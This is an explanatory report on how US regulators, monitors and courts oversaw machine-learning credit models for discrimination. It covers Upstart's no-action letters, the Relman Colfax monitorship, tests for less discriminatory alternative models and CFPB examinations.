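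In the termination order, which Consumer Finance Monitor quotes, the CFPB explained why it needed time. It was concerned that the public might take the letter to mean that the agency had found Upstart's model lawful. After almost five years of reports, the CFPB "has not performed the analysis necessary" to decide whether the model violated ECOA. To keep the letter in force responsibly, it would have to monitor the model and every change more rigorously, and it agreed with Upstart that such a review would prevent quick business decisions.

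Review of this kind works best on a product that stays the same while the agency studies it. Upstart released nine major versions of its model between 2014 and 2020, about one every eight months, along with numerous minor ones. At that pace, a 36-month letter would cover four or five major versions. Delay could also affect many loans. Upstart's bank partners made 1.3 million loans in 2021, and at that rate they would have made more than 150,000 in the 44 days that Upstart waited, all without the variables it wanted to add. But new variables can make a model that passed its last test begin to discriminate, so the CFPB had good reason to want to see them first.

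### How the FDA approves changes in advance

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced the same problem with medical devices. The maker of an authorised device usually needs a new authorisation before it makes a significant change. This rule doesn't suit software that improves through retraining. In 2019 the FDA proposed predetermined change control plans, in which the maker describes the changes it expects to make so that the agency can review them all at once.

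Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022. McDermott Will & Emery's *AI/ML-Enabled Device Software Functions* identifies the provision as section 3308 of the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2023, which added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. According to FDA slides, the law covers every type of device, whether or not it uses AI.

The FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and a new version in August 2025. The new version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the planned modifications, set out the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and assess their impact. For example, the maker of software that looks for signs of stroke on brain scans might propose to retrain it on scans from additional hospitals, and to release each new version only if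 it misses no more strokes than the last on a fixed set of test scans. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release versions that meet it without a new submission for each. Machine learning prompted the creation of such plans. According to King & Spalding (2024), the FDA acknowledged that most of the plans it had reviewed concerned machine learning, and in August 2024 it published draft guidance on plans for other devices.

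A similar plan for Upstart might have allowed it to retrain on new repayment data and add agreed kinds of variables, as long as each version passed set tests of accuracy and of gaps between groups. Upstart would have reported the results afterwards and asked for a full review only for changes outside the plan, such as using a new kind of data. The CFPB might still have needed to review the April 2022 changes, depending on the new variables, but it would have had fewer routine changes to examine and more time for unusual ones.

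The CFPB wrote the conditions of the 2020 letter, so it could probably have included such a plan without a new statute. But it would have needed a threshold for acceptable results. A maker of stroke software can count missed strokes, and the FDA can decide how many are too many. The CFPB had never stated how large a gap in approvals between groups was acceptable, and that uncertainty led Upstart to ask for a letter.

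The two agencies also differ in their power over companies that do not cooperate. A company generally needs the FDA's authorisation to sell a device of this kind, so a change plan relieves it of a burden it can't otherwise avoid. Lenders don't need the CFPB's permission to use a credit model. When review became inconvenient, Upstart gave up its protection and kept lending. It remained subject to ECOA and said it would still test every model update before using it, but it no longer had to show the CFPB the results or notify it of changes.

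### Learning, certainty and favouritism

At the time, the CFPB justified the 2017 letter mainly as a way to learn. In *Supporting consumer-friendly innovation*, the agency said it hoped to find out how new data and modelling techniques affect people's access to credit, and how companies could manage the legal risks. Upstart gave it years of data on a working model, from which it learned things it could hardly have learned otherwise. Upstart also benefited, and credited the process with making it a better company.

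Little of what the CFPB learned reached anyone else. The highlights it published in August 2019 fill a single blog post, and the detailed plans were confidential. More importantly, the agency did not turn what it learned into a standard. In its 2020 application, written after three years of reporting, Upstart still complained of "significant legal ambiguities" about models like its own. If the CFPB had published the tests it considered adequate, or amended Regulation B to include them, every lender could have used them.

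The legal certainty was also narrow, since only the CFPB had agreed to hold back from enforcement. Even so, it has some value for a young company seeking investors and bank partners. *No-Action Letters policy changes appreciated, but recommended changes remain*, a 2025 statement from the trade association America's Credit Unions, supports such letters because they let credit unions test products without fear of inadvertently breaking a rule.

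The main objection is that the certainty went to one firm. The CFPB's *Policy Statement on No-Action Letters* (2025) criticizes the agency's own earlier practice, noting that other companies had similar models, but Upstart became a market leader after receiving its letter, and outside observers appeared to take the letter as an endorsement. Upstart's shares began trading on 16 December 2020, about two weeks after the second letter, at a valuation of $1.88 billion. This timing does not prove that the letters caused Upstart's success, and a company with a more accurate model might have led the market anyway. But a rival could reasonably complain that the government had given Upstart an advantage.

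The CFPB acted on that criticism in 2022. In May, it called its no-action programme and a related testing scheme ineffective, and complained that some participants had publicly claimed benefits that the agency had not given them (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB scraps No Action Letter and Compliance Assistance Sandbox programs*, 2022). It formally rescinded both policies in September, saying they had failed to promote innovation that helped consumers and had not been transparent enough (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB rescinds No-Action Letter and Compliance Assistance Sandbox policies*, 2022).

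In January 2025, in the last days of Rohit Chopra's term as director, the CFPB revived the no-action letter with much stricter conditions. It would not issue a letter on any topic to only one firm, and would invite an applicant's competitors to apply. Applications would be open to public comment for 60 days. Letters would last two years, and recipients could not advertise them and would have to consent to CFPB examination. Applicants would also have to show that they met an unmet consumer need, and claiming to increase access to their own product would not be enough. Upstart's case for its letters had rested largely on increased access to credit.

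These conditions addressed the complaint about favouritism but would have made the problem of model updates worse. A letter would lapse automatically if the recipient materially changed its product without the CFPB's approval of a modification. The agency expected to decide on a modification within 30 days of a complete application. That would have been faster than in 2022, but a lender that updated its model frequently would have spent much of the two years applying.

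The CFPB, under new leadership, withdrew the January statement on 12 May 2025, before there was much time to see its effects. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), the agency would now issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance. That is an odd reason to withdraw a policy that imposed nothing on companies that did not apply, although the same notice covered dozens of other documents. The CFPB said it might reissue some of them after review.

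## How is a discriminatory model told from a fair one, and who decides?

The CFPB collected reports on Upstart's model for almost five years without deciding whether the model discriminated. The fullest public attempt to answer that question came from Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm that monitored the model from 2020 to 2024 under an agreement between Upstart and two advocacy groups. No regulator was a party to the agreement. Relman Colfax and Upstart agreed on most of the tests but could not agree on how much accuracy a lender must give up to use a fairer model.

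### Treatment and impact

Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of a protected characteristic. A lender would commit it by putting race into its model or by using a close proxy, meaning a variable that predicts repayment solely or largely because it tracks race. For example, if only one ethnic group reads a magazine, and subscribing to it helps predict default only by identifying that group, the subscription is a proxy, whatever the lender's motive. Age is a partial exception, because ECOA lets a statistically sound scoring system consider age as long as it does not count against people aged 62 or over.

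A model with no such variable can still have a disparate impact. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the second of its four reports, sets out the three questions that decide whether the impact is unlawful:

1. Does the model put a protected group at a material disadvantage?
2. If so, does it serve a legitimate business need?
3. If it does, could a different model serve that need with less disadvantage to the group?

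In a lawsuit, the lender has to prove that its model serves a legitimate need, and the person suing has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Predicting default is very likely a legitimate need, so a dispute over a reasonably accurate credit model usually depends on whether there is such an alternative.

Lawyers disagree about whether ECOA covers disparate impact. Caro and Nelson (2024), in *The Arity of Disparity*, call the view that it does reasonably well-founded and widely held, but also cite critics who point out that the act never mentions the effects of a practice. The doctrine entered credit law mainly through Regulation B and its official interpretations. The CFPB has since removed it from the regulation, but it was in force throughout the monitorship.

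### Measuring the gap

The usual measure of disadvantage is the adverse impact ratio, the approval rate of the protected group divided by that of the comparison group. If a lender approves 60 per cent of white applicants and 50 per cent of Black applicants, the ratio is 50 ÷ 60, or 0.83.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has long used 0.80 as a rule of thumb in employment law, so a ratio of 0.83 would not raise concern there. The monitor used 0.90, which in its experience was common among lenders. It argued that a stricter threshold suits an automated credit model because a lender can change the model's inputs and measure the effect, which an employer can't easily do with a hiring process. If the ratio was below 0.90 and the gap was statistically significant, the monitor had to look for an alternative, but that result did not show that Upstart had broken the law.

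The threshold also stops small losses for one group from blocking large gains for another. In a hypothetical example from Relman Colfax, a new model raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 and lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. A rule against any deterioration would forbid the change, but the 0.90 threshold would allow it because the ratio for women would remain well above 0.90.

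The ratio of two groups' approval rates can stay the same while the gap between them widens, as in the earlier example, where both rates rose by 26 per cent and the ratio stayed at 0.70.

A low ratio also does not mean that the model is inaccurate. Suppose that 85 per cent of one group and 75 per cent of another would repay a loan, and that a perfect model approves exactly those people. The ratio is 0.88, so even the perfect model would trigger a search. To reach 0.90, the lender would have to approve some people who will default or refuse some who would repay. Caro and Nelson show that whenever groups repay at different rates, equal approval rates require a model that makes more mistakes about one group than about another. They propose letting lenders trade inequality in approval rates against inequality in error rates, within a limit tied to the model's overall performance.

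Lenders also have to guess who belongs to which group, since outside mortgages they usually don't record race. Upstart estimated it from surname and address, using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. An applicant with an estimated 50 per cent chance of being Black and 50 per cent chance of being white counts as half a person in each group. The estimates for Native American and multiracial applicants were too unreliable to use, so the monitor did not test for disparities affecting them.

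### What the monitor found

The Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a report in February 2020 arguing that lenders who use education to score applicants charge more to graduates of colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed it. Upstart's talks with the centre and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, led to Relman Colfax being appointed that December, a day after the CFPB issued its second no-action letter. Upstart paid for Relman Colfax's work, according to American Banker's *In AI-based lending, is there an accuracy vs. fairness tradeoff?* (2024).

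Before testing began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and grouped them by graduates' income instead. It also adjusted the income figures so that colleges where at least 80 per cent of students belong to one minority group had the same average graduate income as the rest. The monitor tested only the changed model, so nobody outside Upstart knows how the older model would have performed.

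To check whether Upstart's variables were standing in for protected characteristics, the monitor built simple models to predict those characteristics from the variables. If the predictions were poor, the variables were unlikely to be proxies. The variables did not meaningfully predict race or national origin. For sex and age, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and rise as a model finds more members of a group and mislabels fewer other people. Adding Upstart's variables raised the score for sex from 0.65 to 0.75, which the monitor considered a modest gain, and the score for being 62 or older from 0.06 to 0.56.

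That jump was not conclusive, because length of credit history naturally rises with age and may predict repayment independently of age. The monitor therefore retrained the model separately on younger and older borrowers, with and without the suspect variables. A pure proxy for age would not improve predictions within a single age group. These variables did, so the monitor concluded that they were probably not proxies. It still advised Upstart to cap some of them so that, for example, the model would not distinguish among borrowers who graduated more than a certain number of years ago.

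The tests covered single variables, but a machine-learning model can combine variables, as the toy model did with the job change and the short credit history. A combination might track race even when neither variable does alone. Relman Colfax could not rule this out and suggested that Upstart keep weighing the benefits of its model against those of a more interpretable one.

The approval tests found a ratio below 0.90 for Black applicants in data from early 2021, late 2021 and early 2022. Women were approved less often than men, but their ratio stayed above 0.90. Interest rates also differed between groups, though by less than the monitor's threshold. The public reports omit the exact ratios to protect Upstart's commercial information, so readers cannot tell whether the ratio for Black applicants was 0.89 or 0.60.

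The monitor then searched for alternative models by dropping different combinations of variables, adjusting the training settings, and retraining each time. It discussed two of these models, Model 2 and Model 4, in detail.

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
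| Expected profit of lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |
| Within the monitor's limit of 10 points | Yes | No |

Both models narrowed the approval gap for Black applicants, and Model 4 brought every tested group to at least 0.90. The monitor rejected Model 4 because its error was too high, but thought a court would probably consider Model 2 viable. Model 2 predicted default as well as Upstart's model did, so its disadvantage seems to have come from predicting early repayment less accurately. Early repayment costs investors interest but does not harm the borrower.

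The profit figures assume that Upstart's existing model is exactly right about every borrower, which Relman Colfax knew to be false. Even so, they show that the banks and investors that supply the money would have earned less under Model 2, while Upstart would have gained directly because it earns a fee on each loan. Upstart replied that it depends on capital from these banks and investors and that they are highly sensitive to accuracy.

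Upstart updated its model before the monitor finished, so Model 2 became an alternative to a model no longer in use. The monitor instead recommended that Upstart apply the same method to future versions. Upstart's updates had also outpaced outside review under the no-action letter.

### One model, two verdicts

Upstart accepted nearly all of this method, including the 0.90 threshold. It rejected the monitor's rule for deciding when an alternative is accurate enough.

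An invented example shows the disagreement. A lender's current model, the baseline, approves 60 per cent of white applicants and 50 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.83. An alternative approves 58 and 53 per cent, a ratio of 0.91. With 1,000 applicants from each group, the alternative would approve 30 more Black applicants and 20 fewer white ones.

To compare accuracy, the lender divides its past loans into five equal parts, or folds. It trains each model on four folds, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until every fold has been used for testing. A higher score means a more accurate model.

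| Fold used as the test | Baseline | Alternative | Baseline's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.696 | 0.688 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.712 | 0.712 | 0.000 |
| 3 | 0.720 | 0.708 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.728 | 0.724 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.744 | 0.738 | 0.006 |
| Average | 0.720 | 0.714 | 0.006 |
| Standard error of the average | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.002 |

The standard error measures how far an average would typically move if the lender repeated the exercise with different loans. The monitor's uncertainty interval extends one standard error either side of the baseline's average, from 0.712 to 0.728. The baseline has about a 68 per cent chance of landing in that range. The alternative's 0.714 falls inside it, so the monitor accepts the alternative.

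Upstart uses the last column to test whether the model's average lead over the alternative, measured on the same folds, is more than chance would produce. The lead of 0.006 is three times its standard error of 0.002, so the alternative is almost certainly less accurate, and Upstart rejects it.

The standard errors differ because some folds are harder to predict than others. The loans in fold 1 are hard for both models to predict and those in fold 5 are easy, so the models' scores rise and fall together. Comparing the models on the same folds removes this shared variation, while the monitor's interval includes it.

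Upstart has the better statistical argument about whether the alternative model is worse. Much of the uncertainty in the monitor's interval affects both models equally, so the alternative can score inside the interval and still be worse than the baseline. In the table, the alternative does not beat the baseline on any fold.

The monitor's stronger argument is that the law may not require a less discriminatory model to be exactly as accurate as the one it would replace. Under the official interpretations of Regulation B, a practice may be unlawful if the business need can "reasonably be achieved as well" in a less harmful way. Agencies have also referred to alternatives that are "approximately equally effective", and some courts have required "equally effective" ones without always taking that to mean identical. Relman Colfax, the monitor, argued that when Upstart deploys a model whose accuracy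 could fall anywhere in a range, it implicitly accepts every result in that range.

The monitor also tested whether small differences between models persist by training a baseline and a fairer model on loans made before December 2018. The fairer model's error was 8.9 points worse on loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, where it did better on two of five subsets. This supports the view that a model's advantage in development can fade in use. The evidence is limited, though, because the monitor had chosen which variables to drop using data that included the later loans, and it had to use a simpler model than Upstart's.

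Both tests are also flawed because the more loans a lender has, the smaller the loss that rules out a fairer model. With 100 times as many loans, the standard errors in the example would be a tenth as large. Upstart's test would then reject an alternative that lost only 0.0006, and the monitor's would reject one that lost more than 0.0008. A large lender could turn down almost any fairer model under either test, however small the loss.

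Statistics can estimate the loss, but someone still has to decide in advance how much loss the law requires a lender to bear. The alternative's estimated loss is about 0.006, and adding two standard errors puts the upper end of its likely range at 0.010. It would just pass if a regulator set the tolerance at 0.010, but would fail if the tolerance were 0.005.

The monitor, Relman Colfax, acknowledged that a court might side with Upstart. But it warned in its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), that lenders who insist on equal accuracy will rarely if ever adopt a fairer model, because they have already optimised the baseline for accuracy. Upstart said its own search technique could reduce disparities substantially, but it planned to use the technique mainly when the ratio fell below 0.80, citing operational costs. The monitor did not verify the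 technique. Upstart also proposed a lending programme with lower rates for disadvantaged groups, which ECOA permits, but the monitor and the advocacy groups declined to collaborate on it.

### Do searches find fairer models?

The dispute matters more if fairer models of similar accuracy are common. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), by Black, Koepke and colleagues, concludes that they exist in nearly all cases where an algorithm has a disparate impact. The argument rests on model multiplicity, the finding that many different models can predict an outcome about equally well. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the records, so training the same kind of model twice can produce two models that differ in how they treat groups.

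Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, measured how much training many models helps in finding a less discriminatory one. They used three public datasets, on income, employment and mortgages, and three common kinds of model. For each combination, they drew a sample of 3,000 people, trained 5,000 models, and repeated this 45 times. The gap in selection rates between white and other people often varied by about 20 per cent between the most and least unequal models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5 per cent. Each model cost about $0.00004 to train on their hardware.

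Since training is so cheap, a critic could always demand one more attempt. Hays and colleagues offer a rule for stopping. Let u be the smallest gap found so far, p the chance that the next model will beat it, and μ the average improvement if it does. If c is the cost of training one more model and b is the value placed on each unit by which the gap shrinks, the lender can stop when

b × μ × p ≤ c

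The lender does not know p, but after t models it can be confident, at a level of 1 − δ, that

p ≤ 1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

With δ at 0.05, for 95 per cent confidence, the limit is about 11 per cent after 60 models and 1.8 per cent after 500. The improvement cannot exceed u, because the gap cannot fall below zero. If the best model so far has a gap of 10 percentage points, the expected gain from one more is therefore at most 1.1 points after 60 models and 0.2 points after 500. The actual gains in the experiments shrank faster, and after about 60 models each new one improved the result by only hundredths of a per cent. A lender could show this calculation to a court as evidence that it had searched enough.

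These results probably overstate what a lender would find by retraining alone. Real credit models are trained on hundreds of thousands of loans or more, and Hays and colleagues expect models trained on more data to be more alike. The accuracy figures are also less reassuring than they look, because a spread of up to 5 per cent is much wider than the difference that divided the two sides in the worked example. But Hays and colleagues varied only the randomness in training, whereas a lender can also change the variables, as the monitor did. For some simpler kinds of model, a lender can find the least discriminatory version outright.

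Lenders' own practice varies widely. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors. Most described removing one variable at a time and retraining, a method that several considered outdated for machine learning. A few firms built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1 or 2 per cent of the best, while others accepted no loss of performance. One lawyer's firm often did not test models that used ordinary credit data, partly because it was not sure what it would change. The sample leaves out smaller institutions, and interviewees may have described their own compliance work generously.

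Lenders' fear of disparate treatment claims also limits their search for less discriminatory models. Many keep data on race from the people who build their models, so that the builders can't use it. A compliance team then tests the model and may tell the builders to change it without showing them the results. One firm gave its builders a tool that estimates disparities but limited how often they could run it, because repeated runs could indirectly reveal demographic information. The more powerful techniques that researchers have developed usually use group membership during training, and many lenders consider them too risky without a regulator's explicit approval.

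Applicants who suspect discrimination are in a much worse position. A plaintiff has to prove that an alternative exists, but *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) points out that the straightforward ways of finding one require the trained model or much of its training data. The warehouse worker has neither. The monitor had both only because Upstart agreed to provide them, and the monitor suspected that many other companies would not have agreed.

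### Who sets the tolerance

In most firms, business executives decide. Participants told Black and colleagues that the fair lending team advises and the business side may overrule it, accepting the legal risk. Firms also use different rules of thumb for when a fairer model performs well enough. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), a paper on how the law of unfair practices applies to algorithms, lists three common ones: the alternative performs within one or two percentage points of the baseline, falls within the baseline's margin of error, or still beats an earlier version of the firm's model. Some participants complained of a double standard, since lenders may let a model's performance slip by 2.5 or 5 per cent before retraining it but refuse a smaller loss for the sake of fairness.

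At the end of the monitorship, Upstart, the two advocacy groups and the monitor jointly asked regulators to explain how lenders should identify, assess and adopt less discriminatory alternatives, though Upstart and the advocacy groups presumably wanted different answers. In Upstart's announcement (Upstart, 2024), the Legal Defense Fund said the outcome made the need for more guidance clear, while Upstart maintained that its own measures achieved the same fairness objectives as the monitor's.

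Regulators had said little to settle the question. In 2023 a senior CFPB official called rigorous searches for less discriminatory models critical but did not specify a method or a tolerance. The housing department, which enforces a separate law on mortgages and rentals, wrote in 2020 that firms need not bear "materially greater costs" to adopt an alternative. In 2023 it wrote that a somewhat higher cost does not by itself rule out an alternative.

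Kareem Saleh, who runs the fairness-testing company FairPlay AI, told American Banker that he did not expect regulators to resolve the question. Several people interviewed for the same article feared that lenders would game any fixed measure. Lenders could also do no more than a set number required. Some engineers whom Black and colleagues interviewed had used the lack of rules to try better methods that a prescriptive list might have excluded, but other firms had used it to do the minimum and document their excuses.

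The CFPB has published its methods before without making them binding. In 2014 it released a paper on the surname-and-address method it used to estimate race. The paper did not require lenders to use the method, but many adopted it, and it became something of an industry standard. The agency could similarly have published the tolerance its staff applied to fairer models, with reasons. Lenders and courts would then have had a figure to argue about, and the agency could have revised it as evidence came in.

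Without such a figure, lenders learned what regulators would accept mainly from inspections. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that the firm searched for alternatives and documented the search more to avoid an unpleasant inspection than because it feared a lawsuit.

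## What did examiners and enforcers do?

Examinations are confidential, so outsiders seldom learn what examiners told a lender to change. The main exception for credit models is the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), a special edition on advanced technologies that summarises examinations of credit card and car lenders without naming them. The agency published it on 17 January 2025, the Friday before a new administration took office.

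### Building a team to test models

In July 2022 the CFPB began advertising for technologists, meaning data scientists, software engineers, designers and product managers who would work alongside its examiners, lawyers and economists. The agency compared their job to listening to recorded customer calls. Testing a model shows how it treats applicants in practice, much as a recording shows how staff use a script. That year, according to the CFPB's *Fair Lending Report* (2023), examiners continued to expand their evaluation of lenders' automated models.

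The legal expectation behind these examinations emerged informally. According to Willis (2025), in *The FinReg Frontier*, a podcast from a law firm that advises lenders, the head of the CFPB's fair lending office told a consumer advocacy conference in 2022 that lenders should look for a less discriminatory alternative to any model they use. Lenders had not previously considered that search a required part of testing. Examiners applied the expectation over the next year or two, but the CFPB did not put it in official documents until the summer of 2024.

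The CFPB did not say in January 2025 how many technologists it had. It employed 1,758 people in total at the end of September 2024 and had spent about $755.1 million on its operations, according to Orrick's *CFPB issues 2024 Semi-Annual Report to Congress* (2026). The CFPB began 28 fair lending examinations or targeted reviews in 2023, according to its *Fair Lending Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2024). Many concerned mortgages or marketing, so fewer than 28 tested a credit model.

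### Rebuilding the card lenders' models

Examiners found that Black and Hispanic applicants to the card lenders had disproportionately negative outcomes in approvals and pricing. Certain scoring models contributed to the gaps across several card products. The examiners' analysis suggested that the gaps were partly caused by how the lenders had built or used the models.

The exam teams then looked for better models themselves, using open-source software for automated debiasing. Each alternative kept the lender's credit strategy, its machine-learning algorithm and its "external configuration variables", probably the settings a developer fixes before training, such as the number of decision trees. A lender would therefore have found it hard to object that the examiners had changed its business or its technology.

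The CFPB did not identify the software. One common technique adds a penalty for inequality to the quantity that training minimises:

total = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

If λ is 0, training produces the lender's ordinary model. A higher λ allows more prediction error in order to narrow the gap. An examiner can train models at several values of λ and compare them. The table shows such a comparison, with invented figures for the lender whose two models Upstart and its monitor disagreed over.

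| λ | Accuracy score | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.720 | 60% | 50% | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.718 | 59% | 52% | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.714 | 58% | 53% | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.702 | 56% | 54% | 0.96 |

For most of the models they reviewed, the exam teams found alternatives that appeared able to reduce disparities meaningfully with comparable predictive performance. This supports the argument of Black, Koepke and colleagues that fairer models of similar accuracy usually exist, with evidence from models that lenders were using on real applicants. But the CFPB did not define "meaningfully" or "comparable". The monitor's test accepted the alternative in the third row of the table and Upstart's test rejected it, and the CFPB gave no figure that would settle which test was right.

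CFPB staff had examiners' access, so they could build alternatives during an ordinary inspection, whereas Relman Colfax had needed Upstart's agreement.

The CFPB's use of debiasing software suggested that it was comfortable with the results. But the agency did not say whether a lender that trained its live model the same way would be committing disparate treatment, and that risk deters many lenders from trying.

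The examiners directed the card lenders to test their models for disparities. Where a test found one, the lender had to document the business need the model served and the benchmark for judging whether a model met it. It then had to search for alternatives with methods suited to the model's complexity, measure how each alternative affected accuracy, and record why it chose the model it used. Each lender would in effect set its own tolerance in writing, and an examiner could later hold it to that figure.

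By January 2025 the card lenders had begun to carry out these directions, for example by developing a process for searching, but the CFPB did not report that any of them had replaced a model. Its 2024 report describes nearly identical directions issued in 2023. If those went to the same lenders, the lenders were still setting up the process at least a year later.

### A thousand inputs and untested reasons

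Some of the car lenders' models used more than a thousand inputs, many of them not traditional credit data. The lenders had no process for adequately reviewing inputs for discrimination risk before adding them to a model. They kept any input that seemed to improve accuracy, without measuring by how much, so one that barely helped and closely tracked national origin would have stayed in. They also lacked evidence of a clear business reason for using the inputs they had identified as most predictive of protected characteristics.

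Examiners told the lenders to review each input before using it, including how it relates to creditworthiness and whether it might be a proxy, and to look for less discriminatory alternatives. The lenders submitted proposed policies, which the exam teams were still reviewing when the CFPB published its account.

The car lenders also had not checked whether their methods for choosing the reasons in refusal notices were accurate, although the CFPB had said in May 2022 that lenders must be able to check this. Large models make checking harder because many of their inputs are near copies of one another. Willis gives the example of credit inquiries in the last three days, the last week and the last month. An explanation tool may pick any of the three as the reason for a refusal. Blattner and colleagues found the same kind of overlap where good tools gave different explanations.

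Examiners directed the lenders to test and validate their methods. The lenders changed their policies and sent reports on their validation work, which the exam team was still reviewing. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a blog from Willis's firm, said the publication gave the clearest directives yet on fairer models and refusal notices, but noted that the CFPB still had not specified a method for deriving the reasons for a refusal.

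The CFPB left out most of what an outsider would need to judge the results. It did not give the number of lenders or models, so "most" of the models reviewed could mean two out of three or twenty out of thirty. To protect the lenders' anonymity, it wrote "institutions" even where a finding might concern only one. It also did not give the size of any gap or the number of applicants affected, or mention compensation for anyone. It described deficient controls, potential alternatives and the risk of unlawful discrimination, but did not state in its findings that any lender had broken ECOA.

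According to Willis, some examinations were unfinished when the administration changed. The *Fair Lending Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau 2024* confirms that the CFPB later closed every part of its open examinations that relied on disparate impact.

### The federal enforcement record

Willis said that the CFPB's work on models was entirely supervisory up to the inauguration, and that he had never expected it to lead to enforcement. By his account, the CFPB brought no public action alleging that a machine-learning underwriting model discriminated or that a lender could not explain its model.

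ECOA requires the CFPB and the bank regulators to refer a lender to the Justice Department when they have reason to believe it has engaged in a pattern or practice of discrimination. The CFPB made 5 referrals in 2022 and 18 in 2023, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues 2023 annual fair lending report* (2024). The number fell to 4 in 2024, according to Orrick's *CFPB's 2024 fair lending report outlines new focus in fair lending oversight*. The CFPB described the 2023 referrals by type of loan and basis of discrimination, such as race or age, but never mentioned a model.

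Leaving aside the Justice Department's own cases, federal agencies brought four public fair lending actions in 2023:

| Company | Agency | Alleged conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Citibank | CFPB | Staff applied stricter criteria to card applicants whose surnames suggested Armenian origin |
| Colony Ridge | CFPB, with the Justice Department | Sold flood-prone land to Hispanic buyers with loans they could not afford |
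| Rhinelander | FTC, with Wisconsin | Charged Native American car buyers higher financing costs |
| Cross River Bank | FDIC | Kept weak fair lending controls over its loans |

People, not software, were responsible for the alleged discrimination in the first three cases. Citibank employees also gave rejected applicants invented reasons for the decision. The bank paid $25.9 million in fines and compensation. On the day it published its account of the model examinations, the CFPB announced a proposed settlement with an Illinois mortgage lender. According to Goodwin's *CFPB Files Suit Against Mortgage Lender for Alleged Discriminatory Practices* (2025), that case concerned offices located only in majority-white neighbourhoods and marketing that avoided Black and Hispanic areas.

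The case against Cross River, a New Jersey bank that makes loans through numerous financial technology companies, comes closest to an enforcement action over a credit model. The FDIC's *Consent Order* (2023) required the bank to hire an outside reviewer, acceptable to the agency, to assess whether it had enough information about each credit model, including its variables and weightings, to tell whether the model complied with fair lending law. The bank neither admitted nor denied the charges. Morrison Foerster's *FDIC Enters into Consent Order with Fintech Focused Bank* notes that the order does not detail the practices behind it, so the public cannot tell whether any partner's model had treated applicants unfairly.

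The order also required Cross River to get the FDIC's written non-objection before taking on a new lending partner or offering a new credit product. The FDIC was to act within 45 days of receiving a complete request, and its silence did not count as consent. Upstart had been able to give up its no-action letter after waiting 44 days for the CFPB, but Cross River could not leave its order in the same way. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FDIC consent order with Cross River Bank indicates heightened scrutiny* (2023) reports that many observers took the order as a warning to other banks with similar partnerships.

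### New York and the Apple Card

State regulators enforce their own consumer laws and can also apply ECOA. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the new Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the higher credit score. Other customers made similar complaints, and the New York Department of Financial Services began investigating Goldman Sachs, which issued the card.

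The department analysed underwriting data for nearly 400,000 New Yorkers and reported its findings in March 2021. It found no unlawful disparate treatment or disparate impact, according to Orrick's *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021). The bank could identify the factors behind its decisions, such as credit scores, income, indebtedness and missed payments. The department suggested that some complaints may have come from authorised users on a spouse's account who wrongly assumed that they shared the spouse's credit profile. But it criticised customer service and transparency, and Banking Dive reports that the companies changed a policy that had made approved customers wait six months before appealing their credit terms.

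The department found that women and men with similar credit characteristics generally had similar outcomes, but their overall approval rates could still differ. Suppose 80 per cent of male applicants and 60 per cent of female applicants have strong credit files, and a bank approves 90 per cent of strong files and 40 per cent of weak ones, whatever the applicant's sex. It would approve 80 per cent of men and 70 per cent of women. The adverse impact ratio would be 0.88, low enough that Upstart's monitor would have begun searching for a fairer model. The department seems to have recognised this limitation. Goodwin's *New York DFS Finds Credit Card Underwriter Not in Violation of ECOA* (2021) quotes its warning that the data behind a model "can perpetuate unintended biased outcomes".

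### Massachusetts and Earnest

Massachusetts took the strongest public action over underwriting models. In July 2025 the state's attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, and described it as a case about artificial intelligence. The settlement document, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, contains four main allegations, all of which Earnest denies.

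The allegation about race concerned the cohort default rate, the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. Earnest used it to score people refinancing student loans, and the attorney general alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be penalised than white ones. The model was a scorecard whose variables and weights people had chosen, and Earnest had removed the input in September 2017, almost eight years before the settlement. The case is therefore not an example of a state proving that a machine-learning model discriminated.

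Earnest's later practices are more relevant. The attorney general alleged that it never tested its models for disparate impact. It had also designed a newer model partly to replicate its earlier lending decisions, including those in which staff used their own judgement to override a score. Such a model can reproduce the biases in those decisions without anyone intending it.

Until June 2023 Earnest also automatically rejected applicants who lacked at least a green card, before assessing their ability to repay.

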